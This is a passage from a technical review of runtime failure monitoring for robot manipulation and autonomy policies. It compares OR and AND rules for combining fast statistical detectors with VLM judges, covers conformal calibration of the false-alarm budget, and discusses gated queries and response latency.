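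However, the size of the gain in simulation is uncertain, because the published average detection times for the pair are lower than the separate detectors' results imply. In that Close Box test, those results imply an average of at least 13 seconds. The discrepancy is larger in Cover Object. With the box moved beyond its usual positions, STAC caught only 3 of 33 failures and the VLM made all its detections at 12.0 seconds, so the pair should average about 11.6 seconds, but the published figure is 8.7.

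### Why Sentinel stops on either alarm

Agia and colleagues chose the either-alarm rule partly because they had no failure data from which to learn how to weight the two detectors, since Sentinel is meant to detect failures that nobody has recorded. Weights that work well on one set of failures could also work badly on another. The either-alarm rule treats both kinds of failure as equally important.

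The rule is also easy to interpret. An engineer can trace each alarm to one detector, and if both detectors have low false-alarm rates, the combined rate must be low too. A learned combination might be more accurate, but its behaviour would be harder to predict from the behaviour of the two detectors.

Their remaining reason is that the detectors run at different speeds. STAC updates at each new chunk, while the VLM responds rarely, and its responses may be late if the network is slow. Under the either-alarm rule, neither detector has to wait for the other. Under the both-alarm rule, STAC could detect a jittering arm in the fifth second, but the robot would keep moving until the VLM also raised an alarm. In Close Box, the VLM's alarm would usually have come at 23.2 seconds, just before the time limit.

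These are good reasons for choosing the combination rule without data, but they apply only when both detectors are informative, and STAC was not informative on the VLA π0.5.

Agia and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the pair. Only STAC has a proven limit on its false alarms, so the two detectors' limits can't be added to get one for the pair. They suggest calibrating the detectors jointly in future work.

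### Requiring agreement

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that combines its two signals by AND. It raises an alarm only when the observation is unusual and the plan is uncertain. It was designed this way for policies that sometimes cope with unfamiliar scenes and sometimes hesitate before succeeding.

FIPER's first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A small network trains only on observations from successful rollouts, learning to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The two outputs nearly match on familiar observations and differ on new ones.

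The second score measures how scattered the policy's plans are. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells, and calculates the entropy of the samples across the cells at each future time step. Entropy is low when the samples form two tight clusters, one for each side of an obstacle, and high when they spread over many cells. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent policy steps and raises an alarm if both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step.

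The false-alarm bound follows almost immediately. FIPER can only raise an alarm in a rollout where the second score exceeds its threshold. If conformal calibration limits that event to a probability of $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{both exceed at some step}) \le P(\text{second score exceeds at some step}) \le \delta.$$

This argument does not depend on the first score, so that score would not need calibration. For the same reason, if an alarm required STAC and a VLM to agree, STAC's bound would still hold however often the VLM was wrong.

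FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same step. This is stricter than the both-alarm rule in the formulas above, which lets the detectors fire at different times, so FIPER can miss more failures than the formulas allow. For example, if the observation looks unfamiliar only in the fifth second and the plans scatter only in the tenth, each score detects the failure but FIPER does not.

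Römer and colleagues compared the two rules on three simulated and two real tasks, using three kinds of threshold. The constant threshold and the time-varying band both have a proven bound, but the third kind, which treats each time step separately, has none. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Threshold | Both-alarm rule | Either-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59%, 13% | 93%, 57% |
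| Band | 72%, 16% | 98%, 82% |
| Separate for each time step | 91%, 35% | 100%, 95% |

Within a row, neither rule is clearly better, because the either-alarm rule always catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Comparing settings with similar detection rates is fairer, and for these two scores, requiring both alarms was clearly better. The both-alarm rule with separate thresholds caught 91% of failures with 35% false alarms, while the either-alarm rule with a constant threshold caught 93% with 57%.

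FIPER's best published results come from the setting without a guarantee. Even with the guaranteed thresholds, the measured false-alarm rates were 13% and 16%, well above the targets of 1% to 10%. Most of the test rollouts took place in deliberately altered scenes, which the bound does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained the first score on the same successful rollouts they used to calibrate it, although they note that the proof strictly requires separate sets.

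They recommend the either-alarm rule as an alternative when a failure could injure people or damage expensive objects.

### Evidence for the either-alarm rule

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a different pair of detectors. The first estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. The second also receives the policy's newly proposed actions, predicts how the first detector's internal summary of the scene will change, and estimates the risk from that prediction. This lets it fire before, for example, the gripper knocks over a mug. Both detectors learn from failed rollouts as well as successful ones, unlike FIPER's.

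Liu and colleagues published a full count of which detectors fired, for one training seed and a nominal false-alarm rate of 15% per detector. They ran 150 rollouts each of the VLAs OpenVLA and π0 on a simulated benchmark.

| Detectors that fired | OpenVLA: failures | OpenVLA: successes | π0: failures | π0: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Only the action-based predictor | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
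| Only the image-based detector | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |
| **Total** | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

The either-alarm rule caught 21 more failures than the both-alarm rule on OpenVLA, with 15 more false alarms, and 13 more on π0, with 2 more false alarms. Liu and colleagues also added two more policies and averaged results over three seeds and five calibration levels. In these averages, the either-alarm rule had higher balanced accuracy in three of the four settings and scored higher on their main measure in all four. Earlier detections score higher on that measure, which favours a rule that acts on the first alarm.

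Whether a second detector is worth adding depends on how the pair compares with the better detector alone. On OpenVLA, the action-based predictor alone caught 58 failures with 13 false alarms. Adding the image-based detector under the either-alarm rule caught four more failures but raised eight more false alarms. On π0, where the image-based detector was better, adding the predictor caught four more failures with one more false alarm. In the averaged results on OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 77.0% for the pair and 76.4% for the predictor alone, so the main benefit of the pair there was earlier warning.

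These two detectors' misses also overlap more than those of Sentinel's two detectors. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed about 7 of the 75 OpenVLA failures and about 4 of the 60 π0 failures. Both actually missed 13 and 9, respectively. This is unsurprising, because the predictor uses the detector's representation of the scene and the same final layers to turn it into a risk.

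Liu and colleagues point out that if each detector is calibrated to a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the pair's rate is at most $2\alpha$, whether or not the detectors are independent. Here that limit would be 30%, and the measured rates were 28% on OpenVLA and 3% on π0. The limit is only nominal, because their thresholds do not guarantee a rate of $\alpha$ for either detector alone.

### Which rule suits which pair

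FIPER and ReAP each combine two fast numerical scores without a VLM, so their results cannot establish whether OR or AND is better for Sentinel. They do show that the choice depends on whether the two detectors respond to the same failures.

Suppose two detectors each have a 10% false-alarm rate and their false alarms are independent. If both detect the same 90% of failures, requiring both alarms still detects 90% and cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%. Accepting either alarm also detects 90%, but raises the false-alarm rate to 19%. If instead each detector catches a different half of the failures, requiring both alarms detects none of them, while accepting either detects all of them.

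FIPER is closer to the first case. A policy that fails in an unfamiliar scene tends to produce both unusual observations and scattered plans, whereas successful rollouts often show only one of these signs. Sentinel is closer to the second, because Agia and colleagues define task-progression failures as the ones that are not erratic. STAC detected 12% of failures in Cover Object, so a rule that requires both STAC and the VLM to raise an alarm could detect at most 12% there, however good the VLM is.

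Either rule can work on the same task with suitable detectors. Römer and colleagues also tested FIPER on the Push Chair data released with Sentinel, where FIPER's both-alarm rule reached a balanced accuracy of 96% and Sentinel's either-alarm rule reached 95%. The samples are too small to show which rule is better.

The OR and AND rules differ only when exactly one detector fires, so choosing between them means deciding whether a lone alarm is worth acting on. As with a single detector's alarms, that depends on how often the policy fails.

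In the OpenVLA test of Liu and colleagues, where half of the rollouts failed, 21 of 36 lone alarms (58%) were correct. If the policy failed only 5% of the time and the detectors behaved the same way, just 7% of lone alarms would be correct, compared with 26% of double alarms. For π0, the corresponding figures would be 34% and 75%. As a policy improves, the case for stopping on a lone alarm gets weaker, unless failures have severe consequences.

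A team can also vary the robot's response, for example by stopping it when both alarms go off but just slowing it when only one does.

### Combining scores instead of alarms

Both rules discard how far each score is above or below its threshold. A fusion method combines the scores before applying a single threshold, but the scores have to be comparable. STAC's running total and a VLM's confidence have no natural unit in common.

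*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two fast scores for VLAs. One measures how far the policy's internal activations are from those seen in training. The other is similar to STAC but takes less computation. It compares a single new chunk with the overlapping part of the previous one, divides the difference by the robot's speed, and smooths the result over time. When deployed on a robot, VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its own separately calibrated threshold.

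The combination was often less accurate than the better of its two scores, but more consistent across tasks. Seligmann and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a block task with the VLA π0.5, the consistency score reached 0.95, the activation score 0.73 and the combination 0.81. On a drawer task with another VLA, X-VLA, the consistency score reached 0.83, the activation score 0.90 and the combination 0.91. Using the combination avoids the worst result when nobody knows in advance which score suits the task.

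A measure like this requires a single ranking of all cases, which two separate alarms do not provide. A set of published reading notes, also titled *VLA-FAIL* (2026), describes the fusion as a rank transform followed by a minimum. A rank transform replaces each score with its position in a ranking, so scores in different units can be compared. If position 1 is the most alarming, the minimum keeps the more alarming of the two ranks, which corresponds to the either-alarm rule. For example, a rollout that ranks 3rd on one score and 40th on the other gets a combined rank of 3. If position 1 is the least alarming, the minimum corresponds to the both-alarm rule.

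VLA-FAIL uses about 20 successful rollouts to calibrate each score to a 5% false-alarm rate. With exactly 20, each threshold is the highest score in the set, and each detector's average false-alarm rate is at most $1/21$. If either detector can raise the alarm, the bound for the pair is $2/21$, or about 9.5%, nearly twice the nominal level. A single unusual rollout can also raise a threshold considerably.

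According to the notes, the pair can still miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Sentinel uses a VLM to catch this kind of failure, since no way of combining two scores can detect a failure that leaves both low.

### Splitting the error budget

The simplest way to control false alarms under the either-alarm rule is to divide the tolerated rate between the detectors. For a total of 5%, a team could calibrate each detector at 2.5%. The combined rate is then at most 5%, however much the detectors' false alarms overlap, and the team can calibrate both detectors on the same successful rollouts.

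With 50 successful rollouts, the conformal rule gives position $51 \times 0.975 = 49.7$, rounded up to 50, so each threshold is the highest score in the set. STAC alone would use the second-highest, so adding a VLM monitor makes STAC less sensitive. The bound for the pair is $2/51$, or 3.9%. The minimum number of rollouts rises from 19 for a single detector to 39 for the pair.

The two detectors need not get equal shares of the false-alarm budget. A team that expects mostly erratic failures might allow 4% for STAC and 1% for the VLM, though a 1% bound requires at least 99 successful rollouts. If STAC is uninformative for a particular policy, the team should give the whole budget to the VLM.

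Splitting only works if the team can adjust both detectors. GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdict had a false-alarm rate of 9% to 11% in Close Box. The false-alarm rate of an OR combination is at least the larger of the two detectors' rates, so no STAC threshold could have brought the pair down to 5%. To make the VLM adjustable, the team would need a graded score from it or a vote over several queries. The team could also leave both detectors as they are and certify the pair as a single yes-or-no monitor, which takes no more rollouts than certifying one detector.

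### Calibrating both detectors at once

Joint calibration gives the pair a single threshold and a single bound. It requires two separate sets of successful rollouts:

1. In the first set, record the highest score from each detector in each rollout. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these scores for each detector.
2. In the second set, express each rollout's two highest scores as standard deviations above those means, and keep the larger one.
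3. Apply the conformal rule to these larger values.
4. In use, raise an alarm when either standardised score exceeds the threshold.

Each rollout in the second set contributes one number, and a new successful rollout triggers an alarm exactly when its number exceeds the threshold. The usual proof therefore applies to the pair of detectors, even if they are strongly dependent. The scale must come from separate rollouts. If the calibration rollouts also helped set it, their scores would not be strictly comparable with those of a new rollout, which did not affect the scale.

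Liu and colleagues use a similar split within each of their detectors. They use about 30% of the successful rollouts to estimate the typical score and its spread at each moment, and the other 70% to set how far above the typical score a rollout's score may rise. They calibrate the two detectors separately. Taking the largest value across both detectors as well as across time would extend their method to the pair.

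In this invented example, STAC's final totals in the first set have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the VLM's highest failure scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The second set has 19 rollouts, and the table shows the four with the largest values.

| Rollout | STAC total | VLM score | STAC, standardised | VLM, standardised | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
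| A | 6.9 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| B | 6.4 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 5.1 | 0.42 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 6.0 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For a 10% target, the position is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the second-largest value, 2.4. In the original units, STAC fires above 6.4 and the VLM monitor above 0.44. Splitting the budget into 5% each would raise the thresholds to the highest scores in the second set, 6.9 and 0.45. Joint calibration allows lower thresholds for the same 10% bound because rollout A is extreme on both scores, and joint calibration counts it against the budget once instead of twice.

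The advantage shrinks when false alarms rarely coincide, as in Sentinel's tests. Joint calibration also uses up some rollouts to set the scale and needs a graded score from the VLM. Scaling by standard deviations does not divide the false-alarm budget evenly. If STAC occasionally produces very high totals in good rollouts, those totals set the threshold and make the VLM monitor less sensitive than it needs to be. Ranking each score against the first set avoids this, but all scores above the highest in that set get the same rank.

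The both-alarm rule can use the same procedure with the smaller value in place of the larger. Calibrating each detector separately makes this rule needlessly strict, because two independent detectors with 5% false-alarm rates both raise an alarm in only 0.25% of successful rollouts. Each could have a false-alarm rate of 22% for a combined rate of 5%, and the lower thresholds would catch more failures. For a monitor like FIPER, which requires both scores to be high at the same step, the team would take the smaller standardised score at each step and keep the highest of these values from each rollout.

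## Using the fast alarm to decide when to ask the model

The both-alarm rule reduces false alarms, but it doesn't save computation if both detectors run all the time. With a gated query, the fast detector checks every observation, and the slow model runs only after the fast detector fires. AESOP, the monitor by Sinha and colleagues, works this way. When its first stage detects an unfamiliar scene, its second stage uses a language model to judge whether the anomaly is dangerous.

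### Comparing a scene with past experience

AESOP turns each camera image into a score in four steps:

1. An object detector lists what is visible, such as a drill on the ground.
2. A template inserts the list into a short text that also describes the robot, its current task and the job of monitoring it.
3. An embedding model, a language model that outputs a list of numbers instead of text, converts this text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
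4. AESOP compares the vector with a store of vectors from earlier operation, when the robot worked safely.

If $e_t$ is the current vector and $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the stored ones, the simplest score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_{i}\ \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A scene identical to a stored one therefore scores −1, and the score rises as the closest match gets worse. Most published results use the five closest matches instead of one. Using five works better when the store is small.

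To set the threshold, AESOP scores each stored scene against only the other scenes, because a scene would match itself perfectly. The threshold is the smallest value with at least 95% of these scores at or below it. With 1,000 stored scenes, that is the 950th smallest score.

This resembles conformal calibration but has no proven bound, and Sinha and colleagues leave a guarantee to future work. Frames from one flight are far from independent, and the 5% applies to single frames, not whole flights. A team that wants a bound per rollout could build the store from some of its successful rollouts and apply the conformal rule to the highest score from each of the remaining ones.

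### How well the first stage spots oddities

Sinha and colleagues first tested the idea on text-only scenes. Each scene describes up to three objects, and the detector has to classify it as normal or anomalous.

| Robot | Scenes | Example of an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm sorting objects on a conveyor belt | 1,551 | A leaking bleach bottle on the belt |
| Self-driving taxi | 840 | A traffic light on a truck |
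| Air taxi that takes off and lands vertically | 18,400 | A landing site on fire |

They compared nine embedding models with GPT-4, which received the same task description but had no access to the store. The air taxi was the hardest of the three domains.

| Method | Accuracy, air taxi |
|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings (7 billion parameters) | 94% |
| MPNet embeddings (110 million parameters) | 93% |
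| OpenAI Ada 002 embeddings | 85% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 86% |
| GPT-4, answering immediately | 75% |

These results date from 2024, and a current general-purpose model might do better than GPT-4 did. But the small models had a record of what is normal for this particular robot, an advantage that doesn't depend on reasoning ability. In this test the record held 80% of the normal scenes, which covered almost every normal object and combination. Accuracy grew linearly with the share of normal concepts in the record but only logarithmically with the number of scenes, so a few hours on new streets would help more than a hundred more hours on the same one.

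The results with images were more fragile. In a driving simulator, with anomalies such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, the Mistral gate flagged 95% of anomalous scenes and 5% of normal ones. But those figures relied on object lists that Sinha and colleagues had corrected using the simulator's data. With the object detector's raw output, the gate's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. They attribute the drop to the rendered images, which differ from the photographs the detector was trained on, and expect a well-engineered system to perform better.

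Unfamiliar routes also caused false alarms. When the store contained no normal driving from the routes where anomalies appeared, the Mistral gate's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. The rate for a gate that embedded the images directly, without a written description, rose from 5% to 57%, apparently because it reacted to harmless differences in appearance.

A drawback of text is that someone must decide how to put the observations into words. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) applied AESOP's gate to a robotic crane and found that the embeddings of raw joint readings were hard to tell apart, so the researchers had to translate joint speeds into five terms from "very slow" to "very fast" before embedding them.

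### Unusual and hazardous are different questions

Sinha and colleagues tested a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. In one test, they placed a keyboard on the ground. No keyboard had appeared in the stored flights, so the gate fired. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. In another test, a second drone was sitting on the red box. The gate fired again, and the language model diverted the drone to a blue box.

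The gate's score cannot distinguish these two cases, because it measures how much a scene differs from past scenes, not the consequences of that difference. A hazard can also look fairly ordinary. For the air taxi, a flying bird is normal and a swarming flock is an anomaly, but their descriptions are similar.

To test the second stage, Sinha and colleagues gave several language models anomalous air taxi scenes and had each model choose whether to continue or make a safety manoeuvre. For example, a nearby fighter jet required a manoeuvre, but a plane on a known flight path did not.

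| Language model | Hazards caught | Harmless oddities wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering immediately | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, answering immediately | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

Model size mattered much more here than in the first stage. Llama 2 barely did better than guessing, although its embeddings worked well as a gate. Judging danger requires general knowledge, which stored data from uneventful flights cannot provide.

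The published accuracies imply that about half of the test anomalies were hazardous, so roughly 90% of GPT-4's interventions were justified. If 5% of the anomalies a robot meets were hazardous, only 32% of GPT-4's interventions would be justified at the same error rates.

GPT-4's balanced accuracy in this test was about 90%, but written scenes are much easier than video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 attempts at manipulation tasks from 14 public sources. The best reached a mean balanced accuracy of only 77%, though it was two years newer than GPT-4. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones, which suggests the gains from such training often don't carry over to other robots and cameras.

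### Multiplying the two stages

A hazard triggers a response only if the gate flags it and the model then confirms it:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{gate fires}) \times P(\text{model confirms} \mid \text{gate fires}).$$

If the gate sends 95% of hazards to the model and the model confirms 89% of those, the chain catches $0.95 \times 0.89 = 84.6\%$ of hazards. The gate misses 5% of all hazards and the model dismisses about 10.4%. These rates illustrate the calculation but do not predict AESOP's performance, because the 95% comes from the driving simulator with corrected object lists and the 89% from written air taxi scenes.

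False-alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the gate fires in 5% of good rollouts and the model wrongly confirms 10% of those alarms, the chain interrupts 0.5% of good rollouts.

The formula does not require the two stages to be independent, but the second factor must be the model's rate on the cases the gate flags. Suppose a VLM wrongly reports failure in 10 of 100 successful rollouts, and the gate flags 20. If the VLM's errors were unrelated to the gate's alarms, about 2 would fall among the flagged rollouts, and the chain's false-alarm rate would be 2%. But an unusual rollout may well trigger both the gate and a VLM error. If 8 of the 10 errors fall among the flagged rollouts, the VLM's error rate there is 40% and the chain's false-alarm rate is 8%.

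For the same reason, a team cannot use the 77% from *FailBench* in the formula, because that figure covers all attempts, including many that a gate would never send to the model. The team has to run the gate on its own recordings and measure the model only at the moments when the gate fires.

A gate can fire before the video contains enough evidence for the model to recognize a failure. When the arms stalled in Close Box, GPT-4o made most of its detections only at the last query. If a team queries the model just once, right after the gate fires, it might answer "ok" and the failure would continue. Repeating the query a few seconds later can guard against this.

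If the model is asked only after the fast detector raises an alarm, any bound on the detector's false-alarm rate also holds for the whole chain, however often the model is wrong. FIPER's bound similarly comes from one of its scores. The chain also can't detect failures that the fast detector misses, so replacing GPT-4 with a perfect model would raise the detection rate only from 84.6% to 95%.

The ceiling is a serious problem for task-progression failures. With STAC as the gate in Cover Object, the VLM would never examine 88% of the failed rollouts. AESOP's gate can also miss these failures. A robot that smoothly puts a cup in the wrong bin may see only familiar objects, so its scene can closely match the stored ones.

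The team could cover this gap by adding a few scheduled queries, for example two per rollout, whether or not the gate has fired. But the model could then raise false alarms without the gate, so the gate's bound on false alarms would no longer hold, and the team would have to divide its false-alarm budget between the gated and scheduled queries.

### How loosely to set the gate

The gate's threshold should be looser than that of a detector that stops the robot directly, because the model can dismiss a false alarm but nothing corrects a hazard the gate misses. The table shows four hypothetical gates, each followed by a model that confirms the alarm for 89% of flagged hazards and 10% of flagged good rollouts.

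| Gate | Hazards passed on | Good rollouts passed on | Hazards caught | Good rollouts interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 80% | 2% | 71% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 85% | 0.5% |
| Loose | 99% | 30% | 88% | 3% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 89% | 10% |

Moving from the tight gate to the medium one catches 13 percentage points more hazards with almost no downside. Moving on to the loose gate adds less than four percentage points, and the model has to examine six times as many good rollouts.

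Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the threshold because a needless query lowers it as much as a missed hazard does. In the air taxi test, the MPNet gate's accuracy fell from 93% to 83% when Sinha and colleagues lowered the threshold so that about 25% of normal scenes exceeded it instead of 5%. The lower threshold could still be the better choice. For the real drone, they instead recorded scenes with new objects and blocked landing sites, then chose a threshold at which the gate caught at least 90% of them.

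A threshold that looks strict can still produce many queries. If 5% of normal frames exceed it and the gate checks 20 frames a second, the gate fires once a second on average. AESOP sends one question at a time and ignores further alarms until the answer arrives. If each answer took three seconds and the next false alarm came one second later, the robot would spend three quarters of its time waiting for answers. The next section explains what the robot does while it waits.

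Alarms come in bursts. A keyboard that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 200 frames, and the gate may fire on all of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the monitor could learn from the model's answers, so that the same harmless object does not trigger a second query. This would save many queries, but if the model classified a real hazard as harmless and the monitor stored that scene as normal, the gate would stop flagging that hazard.

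Querying the model more often also gives it more chances to be wrong. *PLanAR* (2026) tested eight systems in which a single VLM controlled a real robot that sorted objects. Placing three objects required six checks of whether an action had worked, and models with seemingly moderate error rates on single checks could fail catastrophically over a whole task.

A team that calibrates the gate per rollout can decide directly that it will tolerate queries in, say, 30% of good rollouts.

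The right threshold may change over time, however. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that handle liquids in laboratories, in which a simple statistical model checks the images and passes suspicious ones to a VLM. The scale of the statistical score changed by a factor of about two between two sessions on the same hardware. With a fixed threshold, such a shift could send the VLM far too many images or none at all. The monitor instead sets its threshold relative to the typical score in each run, which handled the shift without retraining. *AEGIS* concludes that neither stage is trustworthy alone. The VLM reported nonexistent failures in low-contrast images and missed real ones when it relied on the wrong frame.

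### Filtering harmless anomalies on a robot arm

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) applies the same two questions to manipulation. Its monitor, FIDeL, stores image features from successful demonstrations and finds the stored moment that best matches the current camera image. It divides the image into patches and flags the image if enough patches differ from the stored ones by more than a conformal threshold.

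Qwen2.5, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, then decides whether the anomaly is a failure. It receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image, and a heatmap of the suspicious areas. This gives the VLM a much more specific question than whether a video shows a failure. A person walking past in the background and a spilled cup are both anomalies, but only the spill is a failure, and the heatmap shows the VLM where to look.

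Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on ten tasks that a person performed by remote control and on a soldering task that a learned policy performed. Without the VLM, the harmless anomalies lowered the true negative rate in the soldering task by 23 percentage points. With the VLM, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failures and raised no alarm in 74.8% of the other cases. The VLM removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures, as expected from the multiplication.

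Those rates are per image. A 25% false-alarm rate would interrupt most good rollouts unless the errors were concentrated in a few of them, so FIDeL's output would need further smoothing before it could be used to stop a robot. Rolland and colleagues also warn that frequent false alarms at the first stage would slow the monitor down, because running the VLM takes a lot of computation.

The choice of gate made a large difference. In the soldering task, FIDeL's image score reached an AUROC of 0.87, while STAC scored 0.54, close to chance. A VLM triggered by STAC would have examined an almost random selection of moments.

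### A memory of failures

AESOP and FIDeL store normal experience and react to anything that differs from it. *RoboFailRing* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead stores past failures and raises an alarm when the current situation resembles one. It then gives a report on the detected failure to a VLM, which works out the cause and a possible repair.

With this reversal, a new but harmless object should cause fewer false alarms because it resembles no stored failure, but a new kind of failure is easier to miss. On two simulated datasets with more than 6,000 failures across 81 tasks, the system detected an average of 80% of failures outside the distribution it was built on, in about half the time the baseline took. On real robots, the report raised the accuracy of the VLM's reasoning about failures by an average of 35%.

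In this design, the VLM explains an alarm instead of confirming or rejecting it. Its mistakes therefore don't reduce the detection rate, but it also doesn't filter out false alarms. The explanation can save time after the robot has stopped, since a person or a planner needs to know what went wrong before trying again.

### A policy that triggers its own reasoning

*Sentinel-VLA* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Sentinel, builds the gate into the policy. It extends the VLA π0 with a small network that reads the policy's internal activations at every step and assigns one of four statuses: initial, normal, new subtask or error. While the status is normal, the policy acts on its existing plan. Any other status makes the policy's language component write a new plan, move to the next subtask or work out a recovery.

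Training this network requires examples of errors. Li and colleagues generated them by altering successful simulated attempts so that the gripper failed to open or close, the arm moved to the wrong position, or the robot went for the wrong object. The resulting dataset contains 11,000 attempts at 44 tasks.

On one graphics card, the system took an average of 13 milliseconds per action, compared with 8.5 for π0 itself and 1,528 for ECoT, an earlier VLA that reasons at every step. In two example tasks, the system stopped to reason only four or five times.

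The trigger detected 97.4% of errors in simulation and 90.6% of 1,000 real errors, including slipping objects and wrong targets. These results show how often it missed errors but not how often it triggered needlessly. A second test used the F1 score, which penalises both, averaged over the three statuses that trigger reasoning. The network scored 0.90 in simulation and 0.86 on real images.

On three real tasks, the full system succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 46% for π0. That gain also reflects the extra training data and a later round of learning from the robot's own successes. The separate trigger may contribute little. In simulation, when the language component assigned the status, the system succeeded in 60.7% of attempts, about three percentage points below the full system, or 13 fewer successes in 450 attempts.

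The trigger has no calibrated error bound, but a team could add one, because the network outputs a probability for each status. The trigger also depends on the policy's own view of the scene, which is a harder problem. If the policy misreads an instruction, the trigger may classify the resulting mistake as normal. An external VLM can make the same mistake, but it interprets the scene separately.

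*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) also reads a VLA's internal features but allows three outcomes. The robot acts if the situation is familiar, reasons if it is partly unfamiliar, and declines to act if it is too unfamiliar for reasoning to help. This avoids spending time on a query when the robot should stop regardless of the answer.

### A small test at sea

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP for a small autonomous ferry. GPT-4o describes each camera image in one sentence, and an embedding model converts the sentence into a vector. The gate fires if the vector's cosine similarity to every stored image is below 0.7625, a threshold derived the same way as AESOP's.

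The store held 1,000 normal images. Christensen and colleagues tested the gate on 100 other normal images and 10 that they had edited to include hazards such as a burning dock, ice sheets or floating containers. The gate flagged all 10 hazards and about 4% of the normal images. Because the test included only 10 hazards, the gate's true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

The gate also saves less than AESOP's because it sends every image to GPT-4o, which limits it to one image every one to two seconds. It avoids only the longer reasoning in the second stage, where a VLM chooses a short evasive path from numbered options or holds the ferry's position.

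The researchers tested that stage on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with fires, flags that warn of divers, people in the water and written warning signs. GPT-5 with little reasoning chose an action that human raters considered acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position. The VLMs had the most trouble with small objects. Across all the models, 64% of answers about diver flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with only 1% of answers about fires.

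The gate may have the same weakness. If GPT-4o leaves a small flag out of its one-sentence description, the vector will look normal and the second stage will never receive the image. The edited hazards named above are all large, so the gate's perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch a diver flag. The five runs on the water do not show whether it would either, because the researchers raised each alarm by hand.

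## Keeping the robot safe while the model answers

A gated query saves computation, but the robot is still moving when the gate fires, and the answer may take many seconds. A stalled arm can wait that long, but a drone may have flown past the only place where it could land.

### How long an answer takes

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues timed each part of AESOP on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer built for robots. Detecting the objects in an image took 0.025 seconds and embedding their description took 0.028 seconds, so the gate could check almost 19 images a second. The language models, which ran in the cloud, took far longer. GPT-4o also took far longer when Agia and colleagues sent it video.

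More recent models are not reliably faster. In *LocalNav*, Baumann, Boyle and colleagues (2026) timed 475 queries to Gemini 3.1 Pro during an object-search task. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) reports the delay on an old graphics card for Gemma 3, a model small enough to run on the robot. For comparison, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reports how long the VLA π0 takes to plan its next chunk of actions.

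| Job | Where it runs | Year | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embed a scene description (MPNet) | On the robot | 2024 | 0.03 s |
| Plan the next action chunk (π0) | On the robot | 2026 | 0.05 s |
| Assess an anomaly (GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step) | Cloud | 2024 | 3.1 s |
| Assess an anomaly (GPT-4, step by step) | Cloud | 2024 | 18.9 s |
| Judge a video (GPT-4o) | Cloud | 2024 | 14.0 s |
| Choose where to search (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Cloud | 2026 | 10.9 s |
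| Reason about a search (Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters) | On the robot | 2026 | about 8 s |

Most of the slow models in the table take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as the fast tier, though the table is not a ranking because the models do different jobs. The delay is also unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds in Gemini's response times.

Most of the delay comes from generating the answer. Baumann and colleagues found that a Jetson AGX Orin can generate about 400 tokens in ten seconds. An output in Sentinel's format, with questions, answers and an analysis before the verdict, can easily be that long. Shorter outputs reduce the delay but can be less accurate, and in the search task, removing the reasoning sharply lowered the success rate.

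Baumann and colleagues therefore trained a model with 4 billion parameters using rewards for short answers as well as progress towards the target. This training and storing the model's weights at lower precision together cut the response time by 80%. The searches succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the same model trained without the reward for brevity and 41.6% for the best cloud model.

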